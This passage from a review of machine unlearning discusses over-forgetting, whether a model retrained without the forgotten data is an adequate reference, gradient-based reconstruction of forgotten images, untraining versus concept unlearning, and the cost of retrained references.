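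Unlearning can also damage the model. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026), about removing people with unreliable labels from a system that judges engagement from video, argues that an update can easily ruin predictions for those people without bringing the model closer to one trained on the good data. The developer wants that better model, and failure on the removed people has no value in itself. Seo and colleagues likewise warn that training a model to be wrong can lead to over-forgetting, which harms its general performance. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models, proposes the rule that unlearning should not suppress a capability that the reference model has.

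#### Why it might not be enough

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues defend their stricter aim by arguing that the conventional one often fails to make a model malfunction on the forgotten data, especially when the data are a random mixture of images. If a request requires a model to stop working on certain data, a retrained model that still labels most of them correctly doesn't fulfill it.

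The first version of the paper also reports attempts to reconstruct forgotten images from the models. These worked on nearly every model, including the retrained one, and failed only after one-point contraction. But the simulated attacker was given the exact gradient of the loss for each image. The retrained model's training data didn't include these images, so the reconstructions must have drawn on information in the gradients, not on anything retained from training. The result suggests that contraction makes gradients less informative, which could be useful, but it isn't evidence that retraining removes too little information.

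A stronger argument is that some abilities don't come from any particular part of the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish untraining, which removes the influence of the given examples, from unlearning, which removes the whole concept they represent. The reference for untraining is a model retrained without the given examples, and the reference for unlearning is one retrained without any example of the concept. The two are the same when the forget set contains the whole class. But Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general abilities such as detecting edges, because many different examples contribute to them and no natural subset could be left out.

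The ability to match photographs of a stranger is probably of this kind. A face model can match photographs of a person it was never trained on, so a model retrained without that person can't define what it means to lose the ability for that person alone. The standard must therefore be direct, such as Öztürk and colleagues' requirement that the person's photographs score like those of strangers. This requirement can still account for detectability, since it rules out a shared target that marks everyone who was forgotten.

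#### The cost of the reference

The usual practical objection to comparing against a retrained model is that unlearning exists to avoid retraining. In research on small networks, retraining takes little time. Yong and colleagues retrained ten models in a total of 59 minutes on one A100 graphics card, and used them to test all seven methods. But a different forget set needs new retrained models, and for a large language model even one may be too expensive.

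Researchers have proposed several substitutes. When the data to be removed were used only to adapt an existing model, Yong and colleagues suggest repeating the adaptation without them. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the original model's predictions on held-out images to show how a model treats images it hasn't seen, and trains the predictions on forget images to be closer to them. *Position* accepts the best available approximation as long as the developer states what it is. But a single substitute doesn't show how much models normally vary between training runs, so a small difference from it could be either a trace of the forgotten class or ordinary variation.
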